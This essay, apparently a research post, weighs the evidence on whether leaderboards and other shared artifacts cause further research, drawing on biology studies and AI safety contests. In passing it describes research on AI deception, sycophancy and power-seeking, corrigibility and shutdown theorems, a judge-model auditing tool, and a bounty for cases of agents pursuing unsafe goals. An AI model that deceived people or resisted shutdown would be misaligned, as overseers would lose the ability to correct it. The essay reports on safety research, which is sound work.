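To compare similar problems, a researcher needs problems of each kind in both formats. In the example, the estimate for conceptual problems depends on the five that have leaderboards. If one of them attracted 9 papers a year instead of 1.5, their average would rise to 3 and the estimated effect would rise from 0.5 to 2. Real comparisons may be just as sensitive to a single problem, because few benchmarks address a disputed concept from alignment theory.

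Now suppose that those five had got essay contests too, so that no conceptual problem had a leaderboard. We could not learn what a leaderboard does for a conceptual problem from any amount of data on the other problems. Statisticians call this a lack of overlap. The researcher could still estimate the effect on measurable problems, which is 2. But a funder deciding whether to build the first leaderboard for a conceptual problem would have no evidence of how leaderboards affect such problems.

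The researcher could extrapolate, but the result would depend on the assumption used. If a leaderboard adds the same number of papers to any problem, the effect on a conceptual problem is 2 papers a year. If it increases the work on any problem by the same percentage, the effect is 25 percent of 1 paper, or 0.25. The true figure in the example is 0.5, and the researcher can't tell from measurable problems which assumption is closer. *Addressing Positivity Violations in Causal Effect Estimation using Gaussian Process Priors* (2021) proposes a statistical model for extrapolating that adds uncertainty for the groups where there is no overlap, which would at least keep a researcher from reporting 2 or 0.25 with false confidence.

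A more cautious researcher could calculate only the worst and best cases. If conceptual problems can each attract between 0 and 10 papers a year, and they attract 1 now, the effect must lie between −1 and 9. Assuming that leaderboards never reduce research raises the lower end to 0. Ding describes worst-case bounds as often uninteresting in practice because they usually include zero, and the bounds here would hardly help a funder.

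The reason for the missing overlap matters. If it is only by chance that nobody has built a leaderboard for a conceptual problem, a funder could pay for a few and find out what effect they have. According to *Incremental causal effects* (2021), a review of methods, the more serious failure occurs when some subjects could essentially never receive one of the treatments. If nobody can write a scoring rule for a problem without changing the question, its Y₁ has no clear meaning and there is no effect to estimate. The funder doesn't need an estimate in that case either, because the leaderboard can't be built.

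### Tractability as a result of the artifact

Tractable problems attract more work, and organisers prefer them for benchmarks, so tractability seems worth adjusting for. But a shared artifact, such as a test environment, can also make a problem tractable. Without a test environment, a researcher may spend a year building one and have no result to publish. Once it exists, the next researcher can try an idea in a week. If leaderboards sustain research this way, comparing only problems that are equally tractable today removes much of the effect under study.

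The measurable problems in the example can show how much. Suppose that half of them would become tractable within five years of getting an essay contest, and 70 percent within five years of getting a leaderboard. With an essay contest, a tractable problem attracts 12 papers a year and an intractable one attracts 4. A leaderboard adds 0.4 to either figure. The averages are then:

- With essay contests: 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 4 = 8
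- With leaderboards: 0.7 × 12.4 + 0.3 × 4.4 = 10

The leaderboards still add 2 papers a year. But a researcher who compares only tractable problems finds 12.4 papers a year with a leaderboard and 12 without one, and comparing only intractable problems gives 4.4 and 4. Both comparisons give an estimate of 0.4 because they leave out the other 1.6 papers, which the leaderboards add by making intractable problems tractable.

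A funder would normally want the 2, since making problems easier to work on is one of the main reasons to pay for an artifact. The 0.4 might interest a researcher who wants to know whether a leaderboard does anything beyond that.

Adjusting for later tractability can also introduce a new bias. A problem that became tractable without an artifact probably had some other advantage, such as an unusually talented research group. Problems with an artifact needed that advantage less. Among problems that are tractable now, more of those with essay contests will therefore have had such an advantage, which makes leaderboards look worse than they are. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls adjusting for anything that happens after the treatment "almost always a bad idea".

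The remedy is to rate how tractable each problem was before its leaderboard or contest launched. This is difficult because the first evidence of tractability may come from the paper that introduces the benchmark. The rater would have to rely on earlier papers or grant applications, and ideally wouldn't know which format the problem later got.

Measurability needs the same care, because a benchmark can make a vague problem measurable. If someone classified the problems in the original example today, they might count the five conceptual ones with leaderboards as measurable, since those now have scores. The "measurable" group would then contain 45 leaderboard problems averaging 9.06 papers a year and 10 essay problems averaging 8, and the estimated effect would fall from 2 to 1.06. The late classification would also remove the overlap, because the conceptual group would contain no leaderboard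 problems.

### Selection in the opposite direction

So far, the organisers in the example have favoured problems that would have done well anyway. Some funders look for neglected problems, because an extra researcher may achieve more where there are few others. If they build leaderboards for those problems, selection will make the leaderboards look worse than they are.

Hospitals have the same disadvantage when researchers compare patients with everyone else. In the American survey data that Angrist and Pischke use, people rated their health from 1 for excellent to 5 for poor. Those who had spent a night in hospital during the past year averaged 2.79, and the others averaged 2.07. People who go to hospital are probably less healthy to begin with, so the gap doesn't show that hospitals make people ill. The difference in initial health may also hide a real benefit from the treatment.

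Selection in the opposite direction could make leaderboards look harmful in the invented example, even though every one of the 100 problems would still attract more papers with a leaderboard than with an essay contest. Suppose the problems and effects are the same, but the organisers give leaderboards to 40 of the conceptual problems and only 5 of the measurable ones. The leaderboard problems now attract an average of (5 × 10 + 40 × 1.5) / 45 = 2.44 papers a year, and the essay problems attract (45 × 8 + 10 × 1) / 55 = 6.73. Leaderboards add an average of 0.67 papers a year per problem to the problems that have them, but selection contributes −4.95, so the comparison shows a difference of −4.28.

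Funders see more research on leaderboard problems. If organisers had mostly chosen neglected problems, the true effect of leaderboards would be larger than this gap. It seems unlikely that they did, given how often organisers advise one another to choose topics that researchers already care about. But particular leaderboards could address neglected problems. The test of AI reliability that Adam Gleave found missing would be an example. If someone built it and it attracted only a modest amount of work, comparing it with adversarial robustness would be unfair.

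Both kinds of selection can operate at once, and adjusting for only one may then make an estimate worse. Organisers might prefer measurable problems for leaderboards, which exaggerates the effect, but choose the less popular ones among them, which hides part of it. The two biases partly cancel in the raw gap. Comparing only measurable problems removes the exaggeration but keeps the bias that hides the effect. If measurable problems with leaderboards attracted 10 papers a year but would have attracted 7 with essay contests, and measurable problems with essay contests attracted 8, the comparison would suggest an effect of 2 when the true effect was 3. To correct for this, a researcher would also need to know how much work each problem was attracting before its leaderboard or contest launched.

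## Evidence on whether shared artifacts cause further research

In parts of biology, economists can count how often scientists cited a paper in each year before and after its cell line or engineered mouse became easier to obtain. In some cases, the timing had little to do with how promising the material was. Two studies using such records find that better access to an artifact causes further research, and one also finds a large selection effect. The evidence from AI is weaker because it mostly comes from comparing popular datasets with unpopular ones after the fact.

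### Five ways an artifact could sustain work

If the marker reading is right, building, moving or withdrawing an artifact should have little effect on what researchers do. An artifact could sustain research in at least five ways, and each predicts a pattern that the marker reading does not.

The most obvious way a shared artifact could cause further research is by making it cheaper to start. If this is the main reason, much of the extra work should come from newcomers, and cheap or free artifacts should lead to more of it.

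Being able to compare results could also keep researchers working. If so, they should work longer on a dataset with an agreed scoring rule than on one without, even if both concern the same problem.

Someone who uses a stranger's cell line or dataset can't be sure that it is what the label says, but a trusted institution can check and certify it for everyone. Certification should help unknown makers most, because people already trust materials from famous laboratories.

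An artifact may also make papers easier to publish. If so, we would expect researchers to work on improving the score and move on when results approach the maximum, even if the underlying problem remains unsolved. If the artifact only drew attention to an interesting problem, they would be more likely to keep working on the problem and find another test.

Finally, an artifact can outlast its makers, who retire, change subject or run out of money. Materials that an institution maintains should have a growing advantage over those that depend on one laboratory.

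People often build artifacts when interest in a problem is already rising, so a convincing study has to use artifacts that became more available for reasons unrelated to that interest.

### Cell lines that changed hands

Furman and Stern (2006), in *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants*, found such a case in cancer research. They studied biological resource centres, which collect living materials such as cell lines (cells that keep dividing in a laboratory), check their identity and supply them to other scientists. The largest is the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC). Its catalogue lists the paper that first described each material, so citations to that paper roughly measure the research the material supports.

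Scientists can also get materials directly from one another, but the owner may refuse a rival or ask to be a co-author. Mistakes spread this way too. In the 1970s, researchers discovered that HeLa, a line of cervical cancer cells, had contaminated dozens of widely used cell lines, so a scientist who thought they were studying healthy lung cells might have been studying cancer cells.

Resource centres tend to acquire important materials, so comparing papers on catalogued and uncatalogued materials would exaggerate the centres' effect. Furman and Stern therefore looked at three collections that each moved to ATCC as a whole, so nobody picked out the cell lines that looked most promising at the time. The Salk Institute gave up its Tumor Immunology Bank because of funding pressure across the institute, and Sloan-Kettering gave up its Human Tumor Bank for a similar reason. Both began entering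 ATCC's catalogue in the early 1980s. The third collection followed in 1994, after its curator, Adi Gazdar, left the National Cancer Institute for a university post. ATCC staff told the researchers that the moves had nothing to do with rising demand for the materials.

The original laboratories had already shared these materials quite freely. The transfers changed who kept and checked the materials and how easily a stranger could get a sample, but they didn't create any artifacts.

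The materials came from 108 papers. In a later manuscript with the same title, Furman and Stern (2010) count 72 from the Tumor Immunology Bank, 30 from the Human Tumor Bank and 6 from the Gazdar collection. The first version compared each paper with the one printed just before it in the same journal and, where possible, with the most closely related paper from the same journal and year. The later version has only one control for each paper, which is the related paper if there is one and the neighbouring paper otherwise.

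The estimate is a difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. Suppose a paper got 8 citations per year before its cell line moved, and its control got 4. Some years later the control gets 2, because most papers are cited less as they age. Without the move, the first paper's citations would presumably have halved as well, to 4. If it still gets 8, the move has doubled its citations, even though the count hasn't risen.

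Furman and Stern's main model applies this reasoning to all the papers at once:

expected citations in a year = (paper's own level) × (calendar-year factor) × (age factor) × (deposit factor)

The deposit factor is always 1 for control papers, and it is 1 for the other papers until their materials move. Its value after the move is the effect being estimated. A separate factor covers the year of the move and the years on either side, because news of a transfer spread early and some materials took up to two years to become available.

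Before the transfers, the papers whose materials would later go to ATCC already had about twice as many citations as their controls, which is the selection effect. In the same version of the model, which compares each paper with similar ones, the transfer then raised their citations by another 91 percent. Together these give a ratio of almost 4 to 1. Selection accounts for about 36 percent of that gap, though someone who looked only at the later years might have credited all of it to ATCC. In the invented example of leaderboards, selection accounted for 73 percent of the gap at a similar ratio, so the raw ratio doesn't show how much of a gap is due to selection.

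The size of the marginal effect depends on the comparison. The estimates from 2006 include:

| Comparison | Increase in citations after the transfer |
|---|---|
| Each paper with its own earlier record (main model) | 135% |
| The same, leaving out the three years around the transfer | 155% |
| Groups of similar papers, all controls | 91% |
| Groups of similar papers, only neighbouring papers as controls | 83% |
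| Groups of similar papers, only related papers as controls | 130% |
| Main model, with a separate time trend for transferred materials | 46% |

In 2006, Furman and Stern summarised their key results as an increase of just over 50 to more than 125 percent, although their main model gave 135. The 2010 manuscript gives a range of 57 to 135 percent, as does MIT News' *How research goes viral* for the article published in 2011. The later version used different controls, so small changes are to be expected. The statistical uncertainty is much larger, since the standard error of the main estimate implies a 95 percent confidence interval of about 77 to 211 percent.

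The main model may overstate the effect of the transfer. If citations to the transferred materials were already growing relative to the controls, its estimate would include some of that growth. The last row of the table allows for this with a separate trend. The estimate there is a 46 percent rise, but the confidence interval runs from a 6 percent fall to a 126 percent rise, so it includes zero. Furman and Stern also noticed a slight upturn in citations two and three years before the transfer period, and they advise some caution about treating the moves as unrelated to demand.

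But a separate trend can also remove part of a real effect that grows over time, as this one apparently did. The increase was about 20 percent soon after the transfer and more than 100 percent ten years later. Furman and Stern tried to settle this by estimating the trends before and after the transfer separately. Citations grew by a statistically significant 3.7 percent a year afterwards. The estimate for the earlier years was higher, at 6 percent, but too imprecise to rule out no growth. A real effect still seems much more likely than none, though its size is less certain than the published range suggests.

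### Which mechanisms the cell lines support

The growing effect is what one would expect if survival matters. Furman and Stern give the example of a micro-organism from a hot spring in Yellowstone National Park, which ATCC preserved when nobody had a practical use for it. More than 15 years later, Kary Mullis and his colleagues needed a material that could withstand rapid heating and cooling, and they used the organism to develop PCR, a method of copying DNA. Small collections are less secure. Of three private university collections that needed a new home in January 2002, two were defunct by July.

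There is also some evidence that lower costs encourage further research. ATCC charged an average of $233 for these materials. Each additional $10 was associated with about 4 percent fewer citations after the transfer in the Tumor Immunology Bank and about 8 percent fewer in the Human Tumor Bank. ATCC didn't set prices at random, so something else about the expensive materials may have deterred researchers.

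The results on certification are mixed. Papers by authors outside the United States gained more, perhaps because American scientists had been less sure of those authors' materials. According to MIT News, the published article also found a gain of 116 percent for papers in lesser-known journals and 70 percent for those in leading ones. But in the 2006 analysis, neither papers with few earlier citations nor papers from less prominent universities gained significantly more than others.

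Citations to a cell line can also rise without any additional research if scientists only switch to it from a similar one. Furman and Stern thought this less likely for the specialised materials they studied, which had few close substitutes. It would be a greater concern for a safety benchmark, which might draw most of its users from a neighbouring problem. A funder who cares about AI safety as a whole would gain little from that shift.

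### Mice that became free to use

In the second case, legal agreements improved access. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2008) studied two kinds of genetically engineered mice: Cre-Lox mice, in which scientists can remove a gene from chosen tissues, and Onco mice, which are prone to cancer. DuPont, a chemical company, had enforced patents covering both kinds against academics and attached strict conditions to their use in research. In the late 1990s it reached two agreements with the National Institutes of Health, the US medical research agency. Academic scientists got a free licence, DuPont gave up its claims on their later discoveries, and the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit repository, supplied the mice.

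The agreements came largely as a surprise to mouse geneticists. Murray and colleagues compared citations to more than 2,000 papers, each describing an engineered mouse, before and after the agreements, which covered about a tenth of the mice. Citations to the papers on those mice rose significantly relative to the others, and most of the increase came from researchers or institutions that had not cited the paper before.

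This is good evidence that newcomers arrived because it became easier to enter the field. The agreement didn't make the mice any more interesting scientifically, so the marker reading can't easily explain why newcomers arrived. The extra research also appeared where the obstacles had been. Cre-Lox mice had been hard to get at all, and papers about them gained citations in basic research journals. Scientists could already get Onco mice but needed further licences as they moved towards applications, and papers about those mice gained citations in applied journals too.

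The later research was also more varied, appearing in a wider range of journals and using many keywords that nobody had previously linked to that mouse. A study like this one would count work that a ranking leaves out, such as Bunzel's on RobustBench's models.

The agreements removed several obstacles at once, including legal risk and supply problems, so it isn't clear which mattered most. The two studies also aren't fully independent, because Scott Stern is an author of both and both compare changes in citations with those in a control group. A flaw in that method could affect both results.

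### Popular and unpopular AI benchmarks

There seems to be no equally good natural experiment for AI benchmarks, but researchers have described which ones people use. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing, using data from Papers With Code, a website that collected published results. Every benchmark had at least one result, but only 51 percent had results from three or more dates.

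Building a benchmark doesn't guarantee that people will keep using it. The true share in continued use is probably higher than 51 percent, because the website missed many results. To estimate how many, Ott and colleagues chose 20 datasets at random and found 7,595 papers that had introduced or cited them. In a sample of 365 citing papers, 14 reported a new best result, which suggests about 291 such papers in total. The website had recorded 95, or roughly a third.

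The same check shows that a citation is weaker evidence of use in AI than in the life sciences. Furman and Stern could argue that a life scientist who cites the paper behind a cell line has usually used the cells or done a closely related experiment. Of the sampled AI papers, only a small fraction reported any result on the benchmark they cited, and only 3.8 percent reported a new best result.

Ott and colleagues also asked what distinguished popular datasets from unpopular ones. Among datasets whose first recorded results were from 2018, they compared 20 of the most used with 20 of the least used, half from each field. The most used datasets had a median of 14 papers with results, and the least used had a median of 2.

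| Feature | Most used | Least used |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated leaderboard | 35% | 0% |
| Launched as part of a competition | 10% | 15% |
| First or last author from a top company or university | 50% | 20% |
| Median number of task types | 2 | 1 |

The first row may reflect leaderboards attracting users, but the popular datasets were also more likely to come from leading institutions and suited more kinds of task, and either might explain their popularity. Ott and colleagues describe a leaderboard as partly a sign of a more elaborate and user-friendly dataset. Makers who expect many users also have more reason to set up a leaderboard. With only seven leaderboards in the sample, these explanations would be hard to separate even with better data on each dataset.

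The comparison also doesn't address whether a funder should build an artifact at all, because all 40 datasets were shared artifacts. The unpopular ones attracted few papers even though others could use their data. The figures therefore bear only on what a leaderboard adds to a dataset, and that evidence is ambiguous because 13 of the 20 popular datasets did well without a dedicated leaderboard. Papers With Code did, however, provide a ranking by listing results for each benchmark.

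Ott and colleagues found no detectable difference, although they had expected competitions to help because the initial burst of interest might lead to more work later. The percentages represent two popular datasets and three unpopular ones, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

Half of the benchmarks attracted little repeated use, but they may still have had a large marginal effect. If a benchmark doubles the work on a problem that would otherwise get one paper every two years, the problem still gets only one paper a year. A well-made artifact may have a real effect and still be a poor investment if few people care about the problem. Ott and colleagues' comparison doesn't include earlier work on each problem, so it can't show how often this happens.

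### When AI systems do the research

Scores may become more important as AI systems take over some of the research. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes a 2026 project from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Agents based on the company's Claude Opus 4.8 model looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in smaller models, including deception, sycophancy and power-seeking.

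For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and trained the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agent used the score to decide what to try next. The agents produced 1,601 methods in total. For every failure, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not seen.

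Chen and colleagues chose this kind of problem partly because public benchmarks already existed. They contrast it with scalable oversight and getting a model to reveal what it knows, both of which are hard to score. They write that without benchmarks, automated researchers "have nothing to hill-climb against", meaning they have no score to improve step by step.

A benchmark makes it easier for a human researcher to start, but agents set up like this can't work without some automatic score. The marker reading, on which the same work would have happened without the benchmark, therefore explains little here. But people still decided which failures the agents should work on, and Chen and colleagues picked ones that were already widely studied. A benchmark for a neglected problem might make automated research on it possible without persuading anyone to fund that research.

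A benchmark qualified only if the untrained model scored between 5 and 90 percent, so that there was room to improve and some sign that the model could do the task. It also needed at least 25 cases that could be graded independently. When the agents had only one benchmark to work on, their results didn't generalise. A funder who wants to attract this kind of effort might therefore have to pay for several tests of the same problem and replace them as models improve.

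Some older artifacts did meet the requirements. The agents used MACHIAVELLI, which dates from 2023, to study power-seeking and MASK to study deception. MASK tests whether a model will make statements that contradict its beliefs. TruthfulQA couldn't distinguish such lies from mistakes, so at least one part of honesty has become easier to measure since TruthfulQA was released.

The score can come from an auditing tool instead of a public benchmark. In other runs, Chen and colleagues used Petri, in which one AI model invents situations to test another and a judge model grades the behaviour. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 used it to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. They tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best reached an alignment score of 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. Tools like this could make scores much easier to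 produce, but someone still has to describe the failure clearly enough for the judge model to recognise it, which is the hard part of a conceptual problem.

This is one project, and its 1,601 methods aren't evidence of sustained research by outsiders. But an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers in the study received $150. If other laboratories adopt the approach, problems with automatic scores could receive an even larger share of research simply because agents can work on them cheaply.

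### From cell cultures to safety benchmarks

A leaderboard combines a shared dataset or test environment with a public ranking. In the biological studies, better access to cell lines and mice led to more research, even though there was no ranking or score to beat. That supports paying for a good dataset or test environment even if nobody maintains a leaderboard for it. The studies didn't measure what a ranking would add.

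The ATCC evidence also concerns maintaining artifacts more than creating them, since ATCC took over materials that scientists were already using. The nearest equivalent in AI safety would be to give an existing benchmark a permanent host, fix its errors and keep its code running. MIT News reports Furman and Stern's rough calculation that resource centres lower the cost of each citation by a factor of ten. The figure for safety benchmarks is unknown. Still, a funder might get more from maintaining neglected projects than from launching new ones. RobustBench, which lists no models from 2025 or later, would be worth considering.

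Access is usually less of a problem in AI, because anyone can copy a public dataset exactly and almost for free, whereas a cell line has to be kept alive and can become contaminated. Moving a dataset from a university's website to a well-run repository often changes little for its users. The biological results are more relevant to artifacts that are hard to rebuild or run, such as environments for testing agents or collections of models that took a lot of computing power to train.

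A cell line can remain useful for decades, which helps explain why the effect of a transfer kept growing. Ott and colleagues found, however, that a large fraction of benchmarks quickly approached the point where little improvement was left. A benchmark might cause a burst of work and then lose its value, so the increase of more than 100 percent after ten years is probably a poor guide to the effect of a single fixed test.

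The materials behind the 57 to 135 percent range in Furman and Stern's study were also unusually important, since many came from papers in leading journals and already had about twice the citations of similar work. A well-maintained artifact would probably cause some additional research, perhaps a substantial amount, on a safety problem that many people already study and can measure. For a neglected problem, even the same percentage increase would mean few extra papers, and there is no evidence that the percentage would be the same.

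Conceptual problems resemble the cases in these studies even less. Scientists already knew what a cell line or a mouse was and had experiments to do with it. Researchers working on corrigibility in 2022 would first have had to agree on what to build, and knowing how to store and distribute it would not have helped them decide.

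## One-time contests with and without a lasting artifact

Some one-time contests ask for essays, and others for datasets or test environments that anyone can use afterwards. Both kinds have a deadline, judges and prizes, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of an artifact than comparing an essay contest with a permanent leaderboard. In the clearest case, researchers were reusing a contest's datasets within months. But organisers who asked for datasets chose questions that people could already score. The contests also attracted different kinds of people, some of whom would have done the work without a prize.

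Five contests in AI safety show the range:

| Contest | Entries | Main prizes | Total of main prizes | What others can reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize | About 99 in four rounds | 17 | $60,000 | Posts and papers |
| AI Alignment Awards | 118 | 7 | $61,000 | Mostly essays and proofs |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | 99 in two rounds | 11 | $55,000 | 11 datasets |
| SafeBench | Nearly 100 | 8 | $250,000 | 8 benchmarks |
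| Misalignment Bounty | 295 | 9 | $3,750 | Runnable cases of misbehaviour |

The AI Alignment Prize and the Inverse Scaling Prize drew similar numbers of entries and paid out similar sums, so the amount of prize money is unlikely to explain a difference between them.

### Contests that produced mostly texts

The AI Alignment Prize paid out $60,000 over four rounds ($15,000, $15,000, $10,000 and $20,000). The AI Alignment Forum's wiki page lists the same amount for each round, matching the organisers' announcements, but gives the total as $50,000.

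Entries fell from 40 in the first round to 37, 12 and 10 in the next three, but these figures aren't quite comparable. For the third round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) counted 12 participants, not entries, and one person could still send several entries. The last round stayed open for five and a half months, compared with about two for the first, so entries per month fell from about 20 to fewer than 2.

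Slepnev attributed the early number of entries to novelty. One entrant suggested that about thirty people had tried early on and then given up because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they could produce. Another commenter expected entries to level off, since fewer competitors mean a better chance of winning. Slepnev feared that fewer entries would make the prize less prestigious and discourage more people. He proposed ending the prize, mainly because he didn't enjoy running a project that wasn't growing. A dataset wouldn't necessarily have prevented that. Some essay contests also attract more people, and a later one on eliciting latent knowledge drew 197 entries.

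Some of the winning ideas led to further work. Scott Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, won the first round with a classification of the ways a measure can stop tracking its goal once someone optimises it. According to comments on the results post, *Announcement* (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018), another participant worked with him to turn part of the classification into a formal paper and entered that in the second round. Alexander Turner won a third-round prize for posts on preventing side effects by letting an agent make only approved kinds of change, then shared first place in the fourth round for a different method of limiting an agent's impact. All of this happened while the contest was still running, so the next deadline may have encouraged it.

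The AI Alignment Awards drew 118 submissions on goal misgeneralisation and corrigibility. In July 2023, the organisers announced seven main prizes of $5,000 to $16,000. One winning team, Ethan Perez and three colleagues, had done much more than write an essay. They had used language models to write 154 datasets for testing other models, and had found, for example, that larger models were more likely to repeat back a user's opinion. Perez had advised the contest, so only his teammates received the prize money.

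Researchers can also reuse a proof. Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for showing that no agent can satisfy two attractive conditions without its preferences going round in a circle. One condition concerns actions that make shutdown equally likely. Among those, the agent should prefer the action with the higher expected utility, which is its average success at its goal. The other condition is that if an action is better than an alternative in the event of shutdown, and also better without a shutdown, the agent should prefer it. Such an agent wouldn't sacrifice anything just to change the chance of being switched off. Four actions with invented numbers are enough to produce the conflict:

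| Action | Chance of shutdown | Utility if shut down | Utility if not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 5 | 4.5 |
| D | 10% | 6 | 1 | 1.5 |

The condition on expected utility implies that the agent prefers A to B and C to D. But B is better than C, and D better than A, whether or not a shutdown occurs, so the agent also prefers B to C and D to A, and its preferences form a cycle. Researchers can now ask which condition any proposed corrigible agent gives up, and Nate Soares, one of the judges, expected the result to be useful for this.

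Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, won the largest prize with two theorems about shutdown and a training proposal. He suggested giving agents no preference between outcomes in which shutdown comes at different times, even if one becomes slightly better. Such an agent would have no reason to give anything up to delay shutdown. To train it, developers would put it in the same environment repeatedly and reward it for choosing the options equally often. In 2024, Thornley and four co-authors tested this type of reward on simple agents in small grids. The agents learned to pursue their goal effectively while choosing at random between shorter and longer runs.

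Work on corrigibility continued after the organisers of the essay contest had paid the winners. It included experiments in a test environment that Thornley, one of the winners, built himself. The prize may not have caused this work, because his entry already contained a long research programme that he said he would continue.

### Recruiting newcomers or rewarding people already at work

Contests select people as well as problems, so the winners' later output can be a poor measure of a contest's effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a contest has ten winners. Eight are professionals who publish two papers a year on the problem with or without a prize, and two are newcomers who go from none to one. Together they publish 18 papers a year, but the contest caused only two of them. Suppose ten newcomers win another contest, and three of them go from none to one paper a year. That contest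 caused all three papers. A funder who judged the contests by their winners' later output would choose the first, even though the second caused more papers.

The AI Alignment Prize looks more like the contest with eight professionals. Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy, who also worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, each won or shared three prizes, and Turner won two. Together, the three won or shared 8 of the 17 prizes.

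In the discussion of the fourth round, one commenter observed that none of the winners seemed to have a full-time occupation other than alignment. They either worked on it already or had enough financial support to concentrate on it for the contest. Turner replied that he was an exception. During the third round he was researching molecule design and finishing his coursework, and he worked on alignment in his spare time, for perhaps five to ten hours a week. But he was already trying to enter the field. He had developed the idea for an application to an AI safety research centre and reused it for a statistics project.

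A prize can still get more work out of people who are already committed. In the comments on the first results, Garrabrant wrote that his winning post had been 20 percent complete for months and that he would probably not have finished it without the prize. He also thought the prize had started him writing publicly and so led to his later posts. Kosoy thought that without the prize she would probably have written her third-round essay much later or not at all. She was usually reluctant to publish anything without substantial theorems, and the contest gave her a reason to explain her research programme in plainer terms.

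The prize also recruited some people. One reader of the first results said the prize had prompted them to put real effort into alignment, because it suggested serious researchers wanted contributions from amateurs. Another promised to hurry a piece of work for the second deadline, then found that the reading had led nowhere and submitted nothing. These are a few volunteered remarks, and people whom the prize didn't affect had less reason to comment.

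The organisers were willing to reward work that would have been done without the prize. After a 67-page paper won the second round, a commenter on Mowshowitz and Slepnev's second-round *Announcement* (2018) objected that its authors had obviously begun it before the contest. A user who appears to be Paul Christiano, the prize's funder, defended paying for good work whether or not the prize had caused it, because otherwise every winner would have to make it look as if they had needed the prize, and nobody could easily check. This policy is sensible, but it makes the list of winners poor evidence of what the prize caused.

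The AI Alignment Awards were aimed at a different group, newcomers, whom *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* calls the contest's "main target audience". The announcement also lists finding promising researchers as one of the contest's purposes. A commenter who had worked on corrigibility welcomed the contest because almost nobody else was studying it. If newcomers published no papers afterwards, the organisers may have found the wrong people, or found good ones whom nobody hired.

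### Contests that produced datasets

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) describes a contest to find tasks on which language models do worse as they get larger or train on more data. Models normally improve with scale, so these tasks could reveal failures that developers would otherwise expect to disappear.

An entrant to the Inverse Scaling Prize had to submit at least 300 examples with correct answers, show how several sizes of GPT-3 performed on them, and explain why the task mattered. The organisers then ran the entries on other models, including private ones from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting the quirks of one model family. They also paid people to check a sample of the answers for the winning tasks, and these checkers agreed with the official answers at least 98 percent of the time.

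The organisers had offered a grand prize of $100,000 and five second prizes of $20,000, but awarded only third prizes of $5,000. Many tasks clearly showed inverse scaling but did not convincingly show that the failure would have serious real-world consequences. The organisers could tell from scores that performance fell, but they had to judge how much it mattered.

In one winning task, the model has to complete the sentence "A beagle is not a type of ..." with either "dog" or "pigeon". Small models can't handle the format, so they answer at random. Larger ones link "beagle" to "dog" but fail to account for the "not", so they answer wrongly more often than chance. McKenzie and colleagues point out that an even larger model might process the negation correctly, and its score would then recover, giving a U-shaped curve.

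Other researchers soon found such curves. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested larger models, from Google's PaLM family, and found that performance recovered on six of the eleven tasks. With a single worked example in the prompt, every task that had shown inverse scaling became U-shaped or flat. These results came out before the organisers published their own paper. The datasets made this possible, since a written description of inverse scaling would not have let anyone run the eleven prize-winning tasks on a new model. The marker reading alone does not easily explain so quick a follow-up.

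The datasets also became dated quickly. McKenzie and colleagues report that GPT-4 got nearly everything right on two of the five tasks for which they had results. A task that larger models can do is still evidence of how scaling works, but it is of little use to someone who wants to fix a current failure.

Research on the question has continued, increasingly with other data. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) cites analyses of the contest's datasets as a motivation, then introduces new tasks on which models do worse when they reason longer. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found inverse scaling in 115 of 1,485 problems, or about 8 percent, from five standard datasets. The contest may have made the question better known, but some of this work would probably have happened anyway, since McKenzie and colleagues found many earlier papers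 in which inverse scaling had appeared, usually as a side result.

Some of the follow-up came from people involved in the contest. Najoung Kim co-wrote both the contest's paper and the study of U-shaped curves, and Perez, who helped run the contest, co-wrote the 2025 study. A count of papers therefore overstates how much of the follow-up came from outsiders.

Sam Bowman, who also helped with the Inverse Scaling Prize, was among the critics of the Awards' subjective criteria and small panel. He thought the Prize had less of this problem because its panel was larger and its criteria were partly quantifiable. Even among one-time contests, the question with a score led to datasets, while the questions without one led mostly to essays. Comparing only one-time contests therefore removes the effect of a permanent ranking but not the effect of how problems were selected.

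One problem, goal misgeneralisation, appeared in both contests. It was one of the two subjects of the Awards, and McKenzie and colleagues describe two of their winning tasks as possible cases of it. In one of these tasks, the model has to round a number to a given number of significant figures, but some large models consistently round to that many decimal places instead, so they have competently learned the wrong task. The dataset has 20,897 examples, and anyone can run a new model on it in an afternoon. On this task too, PaLM's performance fell and then recovered strongly at the largest size. Like the coin game, though, the dataset covers only one instance of goal misgeneralisation.

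### Benchmarks that people used before they won

SafeBench also asked for runnable entries. The Center for AI Safety gave three first prizes of $50,000 and five second prizes of $20,000. The judging criteria included how easy a benchmark's measurements were to evaluate, so the contest selected for measurability even among benchmarks.

Cybench, a set of forty professional-level hacking challenges, won a first prize. When the Center announced the results, the American and British AI safety institutes and Anthropic had already used it to evaluate advanced models. Any estimate of the prize's effect on Cybench's later use would have to subtract the use it would have had anyway. An effect would be easier to see on a winner that hardly anyone had used before.

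The Misalignment Bounty was smaller and faster. It ran for five weeks in August and September 2025 (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, *Misalignment Bounty*, 2025). The organisers asked for examples of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. Each entrant sent a prompt, a description and a self-contained software environment, in which the organisers ran an agent based on OpenAI's o3 model. Another model looked for signs of real misalignment, and people made the final choice.

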